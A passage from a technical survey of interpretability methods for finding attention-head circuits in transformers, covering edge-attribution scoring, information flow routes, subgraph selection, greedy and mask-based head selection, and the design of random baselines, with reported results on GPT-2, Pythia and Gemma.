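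It also can't use the KL divergence as its measure. The divergence between the model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so every gradient is zero there too. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* gets around this with integrated gradients, taken here over m blends of the two sentences:

s_IG(u→v) = (z_u − z′_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_v m(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Here x and x′ are the embeddings of the original and altered sentences, and k runs from 1 to m. The m inside the sum is still the logit difference. The method blends whole sentences at the input, so each run serves every edge, and five blends were enough. The evidence is mixed on whether it works better because its scores are closer to those from real patching. Its errors were not consistently smaller, and over all edges its ranking agreed less well with the one from real patching. It agreed better mainly among the top 50 or so edges, which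 matter most for a small circuit. A simpler version that averages the gradients on just the two unblended sentences did about as well on five of six tasks.

In most of these graphs, one edge stands for a connection at every token position, so its scores must be combined across positions. Positive and negative scores can then cancel, as they can across prompts. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both problems on IOI in GPT-2 small. Taking absolute values before summing over positions changed about 17% of the top 1% of edges. Using the largest score at any position instead of the sum changed a similar share, while using a different sample of sentences changed only about 4%.

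They therefore score each edge separately at each position and add edges for attention between positions. On Greater-Than, their circuits were as faithful as ordinary circuits but used far fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, because an ordinary circuit has to include an edge at all positions or none.

### Information flow routes

All the methods so far need an altered sentence. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use only the original one and never intervene. Their nodes are the states of the residual stream at each position, before and after each block, and the heads and MLP blocks are the connections between them. Each state y is a sum of vectors z_1, …, z_n, namely the previous state and whatever the block has written. A vector matters more the closer it is to the sum:

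proximity(z_j, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z_j − y‖, 0)

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by their total gives importances that add up to one. Suppose the vectors (4, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, −1) add up to y = (4, 1). Their distances from y are 1, 4 and 7, and y has size 5. The proximities are therefore 4, 1 and 0, and the importances are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

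The output formula from the first section splits a head's output into one term, A_ij W_O W_V x_j, for each position the head attends to, and each term gets its own importance score. The algorithm starts from the final state at the last position, keeps every connection whose importance is above a threshold such as 0.03, moves to the states those connections come from, and repeats. Ferrando and Voita report that this takes about 5 seconds for IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC.

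On IOI, the routes consisted mostly of heads that Wang and colleagues had found, but also included several that were active on nearly every sentence and weren't in the manual circuit. These disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted how often each head was active on sentences with three different names. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used routes alongside path patching, likewise describes the circuits found with routes as larger and more generic.

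Ferrando and Voita argue that patching is fragile because its results depend on the contrast sentence. On Greater-Than, for example, changing the start year to one ending in "01" left the same heads important, but changing it to one ending in "00" made the task-specific heads less important. The warning is fair, but they also needed a contrast to isolate the heads specific to IOI. The formula also measures how much of a state a vector makes up, which may not match the vector's effect on the answer. Later components may not use a large vector, and the third vector in the example scores zero because it opposes the sum, even if it determines the answer.

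Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, take a similar approach but check the result by ablation. They score each connection between two positions in a head by its attention weight times the size of the value vector. Starting at the answer position, they keep the 15 highest-scoring connections and work backwards for four steps. On IOI in GPT-2 small, removing the roughly 195 selected connections lowered the logit difference by 5.30, compared with 0.13 for random sets of the same size. They acknowledge that the random sets contained far less attention weight, which explains an unknown part of the gap.

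### Orderings by position and centrality

Heads can also be ranked by their position in the computational graph, for instance by edge count or centrality, but measures based on a transformer's unweighted graph can only rank layers, because heads in the same layer connect to the same nodes. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in layer 9 has 118 incoming edges and 28 outgoing ones, so they all get the same score. Distinguishing them requires edge weights, and the resulting ranking is only as meaningful as those weights.

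PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, is a well-known measure of this kind. Imagine someone moving from node to node, choosing each edge with a probability proportional to its weight and occasionally jumping to a random node. A node's score is the share of time spent there. Gui and Xiao (2023), in *HiFi*, applied this to the heads within each layer of BERT. They wanted to choose heads for further training, not to explain a behaviour. The weight between two heads is the absolute covariance of their average outputs. The starting score of each head is its "information richness", the number of independent directions needed to account for 90% of its output. They then repeat

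p ← d M p + (1 − d)/H

where p holds the scores, M the probabilities of moving between heads, H is the number of heads in the layer and d the chance of following an edge instead of jumping. Training only the selected heads gave an average of 82.3 on a set of language tasks, slightly better than the 82.0 from training the whole model.

The assumptions behind this ranking are hard to defend when the goal is to explain behaviour. PageRank scores a node higher if it is connected to important nodes, but heads in the same layer don't read each other's output. A high covariance suggests that two heads do similar things, so redundant heads raise each other's rank. The covariance also compares the heads' outputs entry by entry, although the order of the entries is arbitrary within each head. Richness hardly matters, because PageRank run to convergence doesn't depend on its starting scores.

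Running PageRank on edge attribution scores across layers would make more sense, since those edges do carry information. But PageRank needs positive weights, so the scores would no longer distinguish edges that help the right answer from edges that hurt it. It would also still rank heads individually, so the top few might not connect to each other.

### From edge scores to a subgraph

Choosing the highest-scoring edges can fail even when every score is correct. Take a graph with two heads, A and B, and a budget of two edges:

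- input→A 0.2, A→output 0.5
- input→B 0.9, B→output 0.3

| Selection rule | Edges | Total score | Joins input to output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | input→B, A→output | 1.4 | No |
| Greedy, backwards from the output | A→output, B→output | 0.8 | No |
| Best connected pair | input→B, B→output | 1.2 | Yes |

Top-k selects the two edges with the highest scores, but one leads into B and the other leads out of A. In the keep-only test, A then receives only altered input and passes on only its altered output, so the circuit performs no better than an empty one.

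Greedy selection, which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* uses, starts with only the output node. At each step it adds the edge with the highest absolute score among those leading into nodes already in the circuit, along with the edge's sender if necessary. In the example it first adds A→output. It then chooses B→output (0.3) over input→A (0.2), which uses up the budget before the circuit reaches the input. The 0.9 edge wasn't available at either step because B joined the circuit only at the second. With a budget of three, greedy selection would add that edge next, and removing the useless A→output edge would then leave the best pair. Growing the circuit forwards from the input would also work here, but it can fail in the same way when the strong edges are near the output.

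After selection, researchers prune every node that has no path from the input or no path to the output, along with its edges. On a subject-verb agreement task, edge attribution patching without integrated gradients selected so many heads with no input that pruning removed its 100-edge and 200-edge circuits entirely and reduced its 1,000-edge circuit to 807 edges. The method had missed an edge from the input to the first MLP block that was essential for the task.

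*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) guarantees a connected circuit by adding whole paths. Each round takes the highest-scoring edge not yet in the circuit, finds the input-to-output path through it with the largest total score, and adds that entire path. Because the graph has no cycles, finding the path takes time proportional to the size of the graph. In the example, the first round starts from input→B and adds the best pair. The second starts from A→output and also brings in input→A. The method's setting K counts rounds, not edges, so K = 2 gives four edges here.

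He and colleagues tested this on graph neural networks, which process data such as road maps, treating single neurons as the nodes. In a network trained to find shortest paths, most of the scoring methods they tried recovered the ten-parameter circuit that theory predicted from among 18,240 edges. Transformers may be harder because their edges can skip layers, and adding up absolute scores tends to favour paths with more steps. The method might therefore use up a small budget on a few long paths.

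Integer linear programming can find the best connected circuit directly. Let x_e be 1 if the circuit includes edge e and 0 if it doesn't, and let a(e) be the edge's score. The program maximises

Σ_e a(e) x_e, subject to Σ_e x_e ≤ k

with further conditions that keep the circuit connected. An edge can be in the circuit only if both of its nodes are. Every node except the input needs at least one selected edge leading in, and every node except the output needs at least one leading out. Since the graph has no cycles, these conditions put every selected node on a path from input to output. In the example, the program would choose input→B→output. It can take very long on large graphs, however, and it maximises a sum of scores, which isn't the same as faithfulness.

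### The Technion entry to the 2025 shared task

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tested how much better selection can help. Their group, based mostly at the Technion in Israel, kept the scores from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients and changed only what happens afterwards. They tried three changes:

- **Bootstrapping.** They drew ten random samples from the training data, with replacement, and scored every edge on each. They kept an edge only if a 95% interval around its mean score lay entirely on one side of a threshold. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others.
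- **A positive-negative ratio.** They filled a fixed share of the budget with the highest positive scores and the rest with the highest remaining scores of either sign. This prevents a ranking by absolute score from selecting too many harmful edges.
- **Integer linear programming** in place of greedy selection.

The bootstrap filter will let through some edges of uncertain sign because its interval is about three times too narrow. The spread of scores across bootstrap samples already estimates the uncertainty of the score, but the filter divides that spread by the square root of the number of samples.

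For the final test, they combined linear programming with the ratio for CMD and with bootstrapping for CPR. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Gemma-2 on IOI, multiple-choice questions and easy school science questions.

| Task | Model | CMD, greedy | CMD, new | CPR, greedy | CPR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| IOI | Qwen-2.5 | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
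| IOI | Gemma-2 | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma-2 | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Science questions | Gemma-2 | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

The new methods scored better than greedy selection in four of six comparisons on each measure (lower is better for CMD, higher for CPR). Most gains are small. The largest is an 11% rise in CPR for Qwen-2.5 on IOI, and the best improvement in CMD is under 5%. For Gemma-2 on IOI, both scores got worse, CMD by 15%. Average CMD across the six cases is slightly worse than with greedy selection (0.0767 against 0.0754).

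In separate tests on the validation data, bootstrapping alone improved CPR in all six cases but made CMD much worse in some of them, raising it from 0.025 to 0.285 for Qwen-2.5 on IOI. Linear programming alone lowered CPR in four of six cases. It improved CMD for GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 but worsened it on all three tasks in Gemma-2. Combined with linear programming, the ratio changed the chosen result in only two cases, IOI and multiple choice in Gemma-2, which are also the two cases where the final CMD was worse than the greedy one. Three of the twelve comparisons changed direction between the validation and test data, which suggests that differences of 1–3% mean little.

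Nikankin and colleagues found that linear programming was much better than greedy selection at maximising the total score, but the resulting circuits were not much more faithful. They conclude that the problem is probably the scores. Maximising the total exactly is of little use if it is only loosely related to what the circuit does. Linear programming also took so much computing that they tested it on only some of the benchmark's models and tasks, and they had to tune the ratio for each case.

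### Turning an edge circuit back into a list of heads

Comparing an edge circuit with an importance ranking requires a list of the circuit's heads. The usual rule is to include every head with at least one selected edge, and Ferrando and Voita similarly count a head as active if at least one of its connections is in the routes. Circuits with the same number of edges can therefore contain different numbers of heads. If a head's query, key and value count as separate inputs, a circuit of 12 edges can contain three heads, each with three edges from the input and one to the output. It can also contain six heads, each with one edge from the input and one to the output, or eleven heads in a single chain from input to output.

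The list of heads leaves out which components each head reads from, whether it reads them through its queries, keys or values, and which components use its output. In IOI, for example, the list would include the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but not that the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries. It also omits edges that involve no heads, such as the one from the input to the first MLP block.

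Whether a circuit works can depend on these connections. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* took the smallest circuit from edge attribution patching that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit, and found that its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached only 51%. Comparing circuits by their components alone also makes them look more alike than they are. For any two tasks in that paper, the circuits shared at least a quarter of the components that either used, but often only 5–15% of the edges.

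Testing the list as a set of heads has the opposite problem, because it usually restores every connection between the heads, including those the method rejected. The set may then perform better or worse than the original edge circuit, and the result is weak evidence of whether the method chose the right edges.

If the edge circuit contains more heads than the budget allows, one also has to rank them. Summing the signed scores of all the edges that leave each head gives the same ranking as attribution patching. Summing absolute scores, or using each head's strongest edge, keeps heads whose effects cancel out across edges. None of these rankings ensures that the heads left after the cut still form a path from the input to the output.

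## Choosing heads as a set

Methods based on importance rankings or edge scores score each component separately, then combine components into a set. Other methods score whole sets by ablating or patching several heads in the same run and measuring their joint effect, which includes any interactions between them. There are about 70 billion ways to choose 12 heads from just 48, so these methods have to find a good set while testing very few of the possible ones.

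### Greedy selection and its guarantee

Forward greedy selection builds the set one head at a time:

1. Shortlist candidates with a quick single-head score.
2. Test each candidate together with the heads already chosen.
3. Add the candidate that gives the best set, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Choosing 12 heads from 48 this way takes 48 + 47 + … + 37 = 510 tests.

The earlier example had an OR pair (A and B), two minor heads (C and D) and a budget of two heads. A denoising ranking chose A and B, which kept 83% of the total. Greedy selection, if it scores sets by what they restore, takes A first. B then adds nothing, so it takes C next and keeps 94%. If A and B form an AND pair, however, neither restores anything alone, so greedy selection takes C and D and keeps 17%, although A and B together would have kept 83%.

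A standard theorem limits how badly greedy selection can do, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* states it for sets of heads. Let J(H) be the value of set H, with J = 0 for the empty set. Let G_k be the greedy set of k heads and O_k the best set of at most k heads. Then

J(G_k) ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) J(O_k)

The theorem has two conditions. J must be monotone, meaning that adding a head never lowers it. There must also be a number γ above 0 and at most 1, called the submodularity ratio, such that for any set A and any further heads B

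Σ_(i in B) [J(A ∪ {i}) − J(A)] ≥ γ [J(A ∪ B) − J(A)]

The gains from adding the heads in B separately must total at least γ times the gain from adding them all together. Some head in the best set must then close at least γ/k of the gap in value between the current set and the best one, and greedy selection always takes a head at least that good. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − γ/k)^k of the original, which is no more than e^(−γ). The greedy set is therefore worth at least 63% of the best set if γ is 1, and at least 39% if γ is 0.5.

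Both conditions can fail in a transformer. The logit difference isn't monotone, because restoring a negative name mover lowers it. In the AND pair, each head adds nothing alone but the two together add 4, so no γ above zero works and the theorem gives no guarantee. OR pairs cause the same problem when a set's value is the damage done by removing it. The theorem also doesn't cover heads that the shortlist left out.

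### A counting task in Pythia-410M

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* applies greedy selection to the 384 attention heads of Pythia-410M (24 layers of 16). Each prompt contains 200 Bs and Cs, followed by 50 As and a request to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. The behaviour to explain is the count effect, Δ, defined as the change in the logit difference between the two words when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. The experiment covers four orderings of the Bs and Cs: Bs first, Cs first, alternating and random.

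Two scores judge a set of heads, both using interventions at the last token position only. For removal, the experimenters set the heads' outputs to zero and measure the count effect that remains, Δ_abl:

removal = 1 − |Δ_abl| / |Δ|

For recovery, they run the prompts with 50 Bs, give the heads their average outputs from the prompts with 150, and measure how far the logit difference moves, Γ:

recovery = 1 − |Δ − Γ| / |Δ|

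They repeat this in the opposite direction and average the two results. Suppose the count effect is 2.0. If ablation reduces it to 0.5, removal is 0.75. If patching moves the logit difference by 1.6, recovery is 0.8. A move of 2.4 also gives a recovery of 0.8, because overshooting counts as an error. The joint score is the average of removal and recovery. All the other heads keep running normally when recovery is measured, so it isn't a keep-only test.

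The search first ranks all 384 heads by how much their direct contribution to the logit difference changes with the count. It keeps the top 192, tests each one individually, and keeps the best 48. From these, it greedily builds a set of up to 12 heads. With 48 prompts at each count, the search takes roughly 135,000 forward passes per ordering. The initial ranking needs 96 passes.

The table gives removal and recovery for the greedy sets, for the same number of heads from the top of the initial ranking, and for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. (Recovery for the random sets covers one direction only.)

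| Ordering | Heads | Greedy | Ranking | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 0.906 / 0.974 | 0.920 / 0.960 | 0.020 / 0.048 |
| Cs first | 12 | 0.655 / 0.759 | 0.704 / 0.648 | 0.043 / 0.075 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 / 0.914 | 0.934 / 0.831 | 0.061 / 0.051 |
| Random order | about 7 | 0.866 / 0.823 | 0.895 / 0.716 | 0.069 / 0.061 |

The greedy sets removed 65.5–91.6% of the count effect, while the random sets removed 2–7%. In three of the four orderings, greedy selection had 0.083–0.111 higher recovery than the ranking, 0.018–0.049 lower removal and a 0.031–0.039 higher joint score. The two methods tied in the fourth ordering, with the Bs first, where the set has only one head and greedy selection had nothing to combine.

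A second round of experiments compared the methods at eight heads in every ordering, using higher numerical precision. Greedy selection had the higher joint score in all four orderings, by 0.006, 0.030, 0.031 and 0.039, in the order of the table. Only the random ordering had enough different prompts for a confidence interval, which was 0.015 to 0.065.

These gains are much smaller than greedy selection's lead over random sets. In the three orderings where greedy selection beat the ranking in the first round, its lead over random sets was 20 to 26 times its lead over the ranking. The ranking alone therefore achieved about 95% of greedy selection's improvement over random sets, using a small fraction of the compute.

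Even the small gain may not come from testing heads together, because greedy selection chose its heads by the joint score used in the comparison, whereas the ranking used direct contributions. A fairer comparison would rank the same 48 candidates by their single-head joint scores, which the paper acknowledges it didn't test. The choice of score also affects the results. When greedy selection maximised removal alone, average removal rose from 0.836 to 0.890, but average recovery dropped from 0.868 to 0.645.

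The gain is probably small in part because the heads' effects are nearly additive in this task. Across 500 sampled sets per ordering, the sum of the heads' direct contributions correlated at 0.84–0.92 with the measured effect of ablating them together. The experiment also suits direct attribution, because it intervenes only at the last position and so doesn't test heads that write at earlier positions. The ranking by direct contribution beat the ranking by single-head patching in all four orderings. Joint search may help more in a circuit like IOI, which has backup heads and longer chains.

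How many heads are enough depends on the ordering. These are the greedy sets' removal and recovery as they grow:

| Heads | Bs first | Cs first | Alternating | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.906 / 0.974 | 0.142 / 0.165 | 0.465 / 0.482 | 0.254 / 0.281 |
| 2 | 0.908 / 0.975 | 0.285 / 0.312 | 0.781 / 0.815 | 0.448 / 0.472 |
| 4 | 0.911 / 0.976 | 0.463 / 0.518 | 0.919 / 0.917 | 0.745 / 0.721 |
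| 8 | 0.918 / 0.979 | 0.598 / 0.693 | 0.927 / 0.922 | 0.875 / 0.835 |
| 12 | 0.920 / 0.981 | 0.655 / 0.759 | 0.931 / 0.926 | 0.892 / 0.851 |

When the Bs come first, head 10.2 accounts for nearly all of the effect, so any set of eight heads that includes it should score well, and the gain of only 0.006 at that size is unsurprising. When the Cs come first, the scores are still rising at 12 heads.

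To check the theorem's conditions, the experimenters also took two pools of eight heads for each ordering and scored all 256 subsets of each pool. Adding a head lowered the joint score in 17–31% of cases, and the lowest values of γ were between −5.8 and −2.6. A negative γ means that some heads lower the score when added separately but raise it when added together. For example, if a set recovers 0.9 of the effect, a head that adds 1.0 overshoots and cuts recovery to 0.1, while a head that subtracts 0.9 cuts it to 0. Adding both heads brings the total to 1.0, which is perfect recovery.

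The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the joint score. The paper's version applies to a different score, which does not penalize overshooting. Greedy selection still came within 0.021–0.043 of the best subset in these small pools, which is good, though the shortfall is about as large as the gain over the ranking.

The same sets of heads also mattered at other counts, with an average removal of 0.61–0.84 on three new pairs of counts. They carried over less reliably between orderings. When eight heads selected on one ordering were tested on another, recovery ranged from −0.84 to 0.89.

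### From symbols to sentences

The next experiment in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* tests whether heads selected on strings of Bs and Cs also matter for ordinary sentences. Each prompt contains 16 reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and a question about whether more of them indicate one state than the other. Every prompt uses each state word eight times, so the model can't get the answer by counting them. Pythia-410M answered 77.2% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

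The experimenters selected eight heads on symbol prompts with "yes" and "no" as the two answers, then ablated the same eight on the report task. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating random sets of heads matched by layer lowered it by 0.8 points, and ablating eight heads selected on the report task itself lowered it by 15.2. In the second round of experiments, ablating the heads selected on symbol prompts lowered accuracy by 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in the larger Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2.

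The shared heads clearly play a role in both tasks, but they may help to write the final "yes" or "no", which both tasks require, rather than weigh evidence. The result also doesn't show that greedy selection transfers better than a ranking would, because the only other heads carried over from outside the task were chosen at random.

### Learned masks

Greedy selection builds a set from nothing. Learned masks start with the whole model and close parts of it. Each component gets a gate m between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

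m · (output on the original sentence) + (1 − m) · (output on the altered sentence)

Gradient descent then adjusts all the gates together, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The training loss measures how far the gated model's predictions are from the full model's and adds a penalty for open gates. Voita and colleagues used similar gates to prune heads, but they also trained the rest of the network.

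Learned masks can handle pairs of heads that rankings get wrong, because the effect of each gate depends on the current state of the others. In an OR pair, where either head is enough, training can close one gate without hurting performance, but the other then has to stay open. In an AND pair, where both heads are needed, closing either gate hurts performance, so both stay open, whereas greedy selection may never find them. However, gradient descent can settle on a mediocre set, and which of two redundant heads it keeps may depend on chance.

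A half-open gate passes on a blend that the model never produces, and every gate must end up either open or closed. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) therefore draw gate values at random during training, from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 (closed) or exactly 1 (open). They penalise the probability that a gate isn't fully closed. They gate attention blocks, heads, MLP blocks and single neurons at the same time, and closing a block closes everything inside it.

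An earlier method, Edge Pruning, puts the gates on edges. Haider and colleagues compared it with node pruning and edge attribution patching on GPT-2 small, including a task in which the model chooses "he" or "she" to match a name. The divergence column gives the KL divergence from the full model, where lower is better.

| Task | Method | Heads kept (of 144) | Divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
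| IOI | Edge attribution | 116 | 2.447 | 0% |
| IOI | Edge Pruning | 82 | 0.169 | 95.2% |
| IOI | Node pruning | 34 | 0.466 | 95.8% |
| Pronouns | Edge attribution | 106 | 0.148 | 90.3% |
| Pronouns | Edge Pruning | 40 | 0.070 | 98.8% |
| Pronouns | Node pruning | 32 | 0.337 | 98.4% |
| Greater-Than | Edge attribution | 113 | 0.086 | 97.1% |
| Greater-Than | Edge Pruning | 36 | 0.044 | 97.0% |
| Greater-Than | Node pruning | 9 | 0.048 | 99.2% |

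On Greater-Than, node pruning did about as well as Edge Pruning with a quarter of the heads. It also kept fewer heads on the other two tasks, but its divergence was about three times as high on one and five times as high on the other, so part of the reduction came from sacrificing faithfulness. Counting heads also puts the edge methods at a disadvantage, because a head counts in full even if they remove most of its connections. Edge attribution kept 116 heads on IOI but had an accuracy of zero, which suggests that the comparison doesn't show that method at its best.

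Node pruning took 350 seconds and used 6.3 GB of memory, while Edge Pruning took 2,756 seconds and used 33.4 GB. Edge attribution took only 21 seconds but used 72.8 GB, because it loaded the whole dataset as one batch. Haider and colleagues ran node pruning on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using a single 40 GB graphics processor, and removed 91% of its heads on IOI. Node pruning doesn't show how the heads connect. It also doesn't let the researcher set the budget directly. The researcher has to adjust the weight of the penalty instead, and performance collapses beyond a certain weight.

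Learning a mask usually requires an altered version of each sentence. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses noise instead. It replaces a head's output with λ · h + (1 − λ) · ε, where h is the normal output and ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as the head's outputs over a batch of prompts. Training keeps the predictions close to the full model's while limiting how much information gets through, an idea called the information bottleneck. The method then ranks the heads by λ and keeps the top k, although training sets all the scores together.

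On IOI in GPT-2 small, the noise method kept a higher logit difference than ACDC, attribution patching and an older mask method when the sets were small, but a lower one above 90 heads. On Greater-Than, it did worse than ACDC with small sets and about as well above 70 heads. With fewer than about 45 heads, it also did worse on Greater-Than than a version of itself whose gates can close fully. Bian and colleagues consider such small sets less meaningful because all the versions depart so far from the full model. But 45 heads is almost a third of the heads in GPT-2 small, and a set that someone hopes to explain head by head will usually be smaller. On the larger GPT-2 XL, the noise method performed about as well as edge attribution patching on IOI. The method needs a separate training run for each task.

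### Sets in which any few heads are enough

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, define a set of heads by how replaceable its members are. They look for the smallest set such that, after the whole set is removed from the model, putting back any K of its heads restores a chosen share ε of the lost performance. They also require that the model does poorly without the set. Without this requirement, any set of K heads would qualify, because putting all K back restores the full model.

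An exact search would have to consider every possible set, so the method approximates it in two stages. The first stage removes all the heads in five neighbouring layers at a time and keeps the quarter of layers that matters most. The second stage draws ten random subsets of the heads in those layers, each half the size of the candidate set. If the worst subset fails to restore enough performance, the method discards its heads. Otherwise it halves the subset size. This continues until the subset size reaches K. The search was run 20 times per task on Gemma-9B, with K = 10 and ε = 0.25.

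The heads for judging grammar were mostly in early layers, those for word problems were in both early and late layers, and those for checking sums were spread throughout the model. Each task also had some especially important heads that overlapped little with those for the other tasks. This evidence is indirect because performance here means how well a simple classifier can separate correct from incorrect examples using the model's final representation. A head can therefore count as important even if the model never uses its information to answer. The threshold of a quarter of the lost performance is also low.

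The definition suits large groups of interchangeable heads, which single-head ablation tends to miss, but not chains of heads that do different jobs. In IOI, for example, restoring only the name movers doesn't replace the missing signal from the S-inhibition heads. A circuit whose parts all have to work can meet the definition only if K is as large as the circuit.

### Pruning first and tracing connections afterwards

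Path patching shows which heads feed which, but it has to test many pairs of heads. A two-stage pipeline uses a quick score to discard most heads and traces connections only among the rest. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP* (Accelerated Path Patching), adapted a pruning method called FLAP, which scores heads by the size of their weights and activations. Because FLAP tends to discard heads that are active only on the task in question, they added a second version that scores the difference between activations on the original and altered sentences:

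score = |W| · ‖X_original − X_altered‖

Here W is a weight and X the activations it multiplies. A head that does the same thing on both sentences scores close to zero.

Pruning alone gave circuits that were too large. Andersen and colleagues compared the pruned circuits with circuits from an automated form of path patching on five tasks in GPT-2 small. At matched performance, the path patching circuits were at least 48% smaller than those from ordinary FLAP and at least 4% smaller than those from the difference-based version. The difference-based version discarded 68% of the model's heads on average and still kept 86% of those that path patching had found. Ordinary FLAP kept about as many of the path patching heads but discarded only 45% of the model's heads. For gendered pronouns, ordinary FLAP needed 87 heads and the difference-based version needed 38.

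The full pipeline keeps every head that either version selects, because some heads matter to the task but behave alike on both sentences. Across the tasks and models, it removed an average of 56% of the heads before path patching began and cut computing time by 60–93%. The time saved can exceed 56% because keeping 44% of the heads leaves about 19% of the pairs.

The resulting circuits performed about as well as those from path patching on the whole model and overlapped substantially with them. But as with the shortlist in greedy selection, the second stage can't restore a head discarded in the first. It is hard to tell from overlap alone how much this matters, because on the Python documentation task the pruned circuit contained fewer of the heads that path patching had found and still performed better than the path patching circuit.

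## Choosing a random baseline

Heads chosen at random usually include some that matter. Wang and colleagues put 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in the IOI circuit, so ten heads drawn at random contain on average 10 × 26/144 = 1.8 of them. Only about one draw in eight contains none, and about one in five contains at least one of the three name movers. A method that finds two IOI heads among its top ten has done about as well as chance. The same formula gives the expected chance overlap between any two circuits. Removing ten random heads usually does some damage, so a removal test has to show that removing the selected ten does more.

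### Which random sets to compare with

A random set should resemble the selection in everything except what the researcher wants to test.

| Random control | What it has in common with the selection | What a better score for the selection rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform head sets | Number of heads | Any set of this size does as well |
| Layer-matched sets | Number of heads in each layer | The choice of layers explains the result |
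| Sets from a shortlist | Number of heads, all from the same shortlist | The shortlist explains the result |
| Random edge scores | Number of edges and the procedure that turns scores into a circuit | The procedure works as well with meaningless scores |
| Connected random subgraphs | Number of edges, all on paths from input to output | Any connected circuit of this size does as well |

Uniform random sets are often easy to beat because many of their heads fall in layers that barely affect the task. Suppose that only the 36 heads in GPT-2 small's last three layers matter, and that ablating each one lowers the logit difference by 0.1. A method that picks ten of these 36 heads at random lowers the logit difference by 1.0. Ten heads drawn from the whole model include on average only 2.5 from those layers, so ablating them lowers it by 0.25. The method looks four times as good as chance, but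 it would show no advantage over layer-matched random sets because it picks heads at random within the layers.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) matches its controls by layer for this reason. It studies heads that concentrate their attention on particular sentences in a model's reasoning, and these are most common in late layers. Each control head comes from the unselected heads in the same layer, but there are too few of these when the selection takes up more than half of the layer. If the selection contains 60% of a layer's heads, the control uses the 60% with the lowest selection scores, so 20% of the heads are in both sets. This overlap makes the two sets harder to tell apart, but using the lowest-scoring heads has the opposite effect.

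Random edges have a different weakness, which is that they rarely join up. Take a random 1% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. In each layer, a path can pass through any of 12 heads, by way of the query, key or value, or skip them all, and can then pass through the MLP block or skip it. The expected number of complete paths from input to output is about

0.01 × (1 + 36 × 0.01)^12 × (1 + 0.01)^12 = 0.45

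More than half of these sets therefore contain no complete path and get the same score as an empty circuit. Connected random subgraphs avoid this problem. Random edge scores, which the MIB benchmark includes as a baseline, also avoid it if the selection procedure builds connected circuits.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes randomising the model's weights instead of the selection of heads, and applying the whole method to these randomised copies. If the method finds equally good explanations there, its result on the real network is no evidence that training produced the circuit.

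### How to draw and count them

If b of B random sets do at least as well as the selected one, the p-value (the probability of ranking this high by chance) is

p = (b + 1)/(B + 1)

Adding one to both numbers keeps the p-value from being too small and sets a minimum of 1/(B + 1), which is 0.17 for five draws, 0.048 for 20 and 0.0099 for 100. Twenty draws are therefore barely enough for the usual 5% threshold, and not enough when a researcher tests several selections and must correct for that.

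A single random draw can be misleading. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) tests sets of 100 heads in a model that takes both images and text. Individual layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84 on a measure of how well the heads can steer the model's answers. None of the selected sets stood out from these controls. Four of them beat all 20 controls of a second type, which also matched how much each head attends to the image, so matching on more properties doesn't necessarily make a control harder to beat. The experimenters reran two settings with 250 layer-matched sets, which lowers the minimum p-value to 0.004.

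Researchers also have to decide whether random sets may include selected heads. Including them shows how the selection ranks among all sets of its size. Excluding them compares the selection with the rest of the model, which usually makes it easier for the selection to outperform the random sets. The choice matters little for small sets but a great deal for large ones, which overlap more with the selection. For example, a random half of the heads in GPT-2 small contains on average 13 of the 26 IOI heads.

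The selected heads should be compared with random sets on prompts that were not used to select them. If no head matters and all 144 importance scores are noise, the top ten will still average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. They may beat random sets on the same prompts because they fit the noise, but the advantage will disappear on new prompts. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) therefore selects heads in GPT-2 small on one set of examples and tests them against matched controls on another. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* instead repeats its whole search after randomly swapping labels within pairs of prompts, to show how good a set the search can find when the labels are meaningless.

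A random control will not reveal a mistake that affects the selected heads and the random heads equally. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes one such mistake, zeroing part of the attention block's output after the matrix W_O has mixed the heads. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the effects measured this way were almost uncorrelated with those of correct ablation (r = 0.057).

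### Testing every set in a small model

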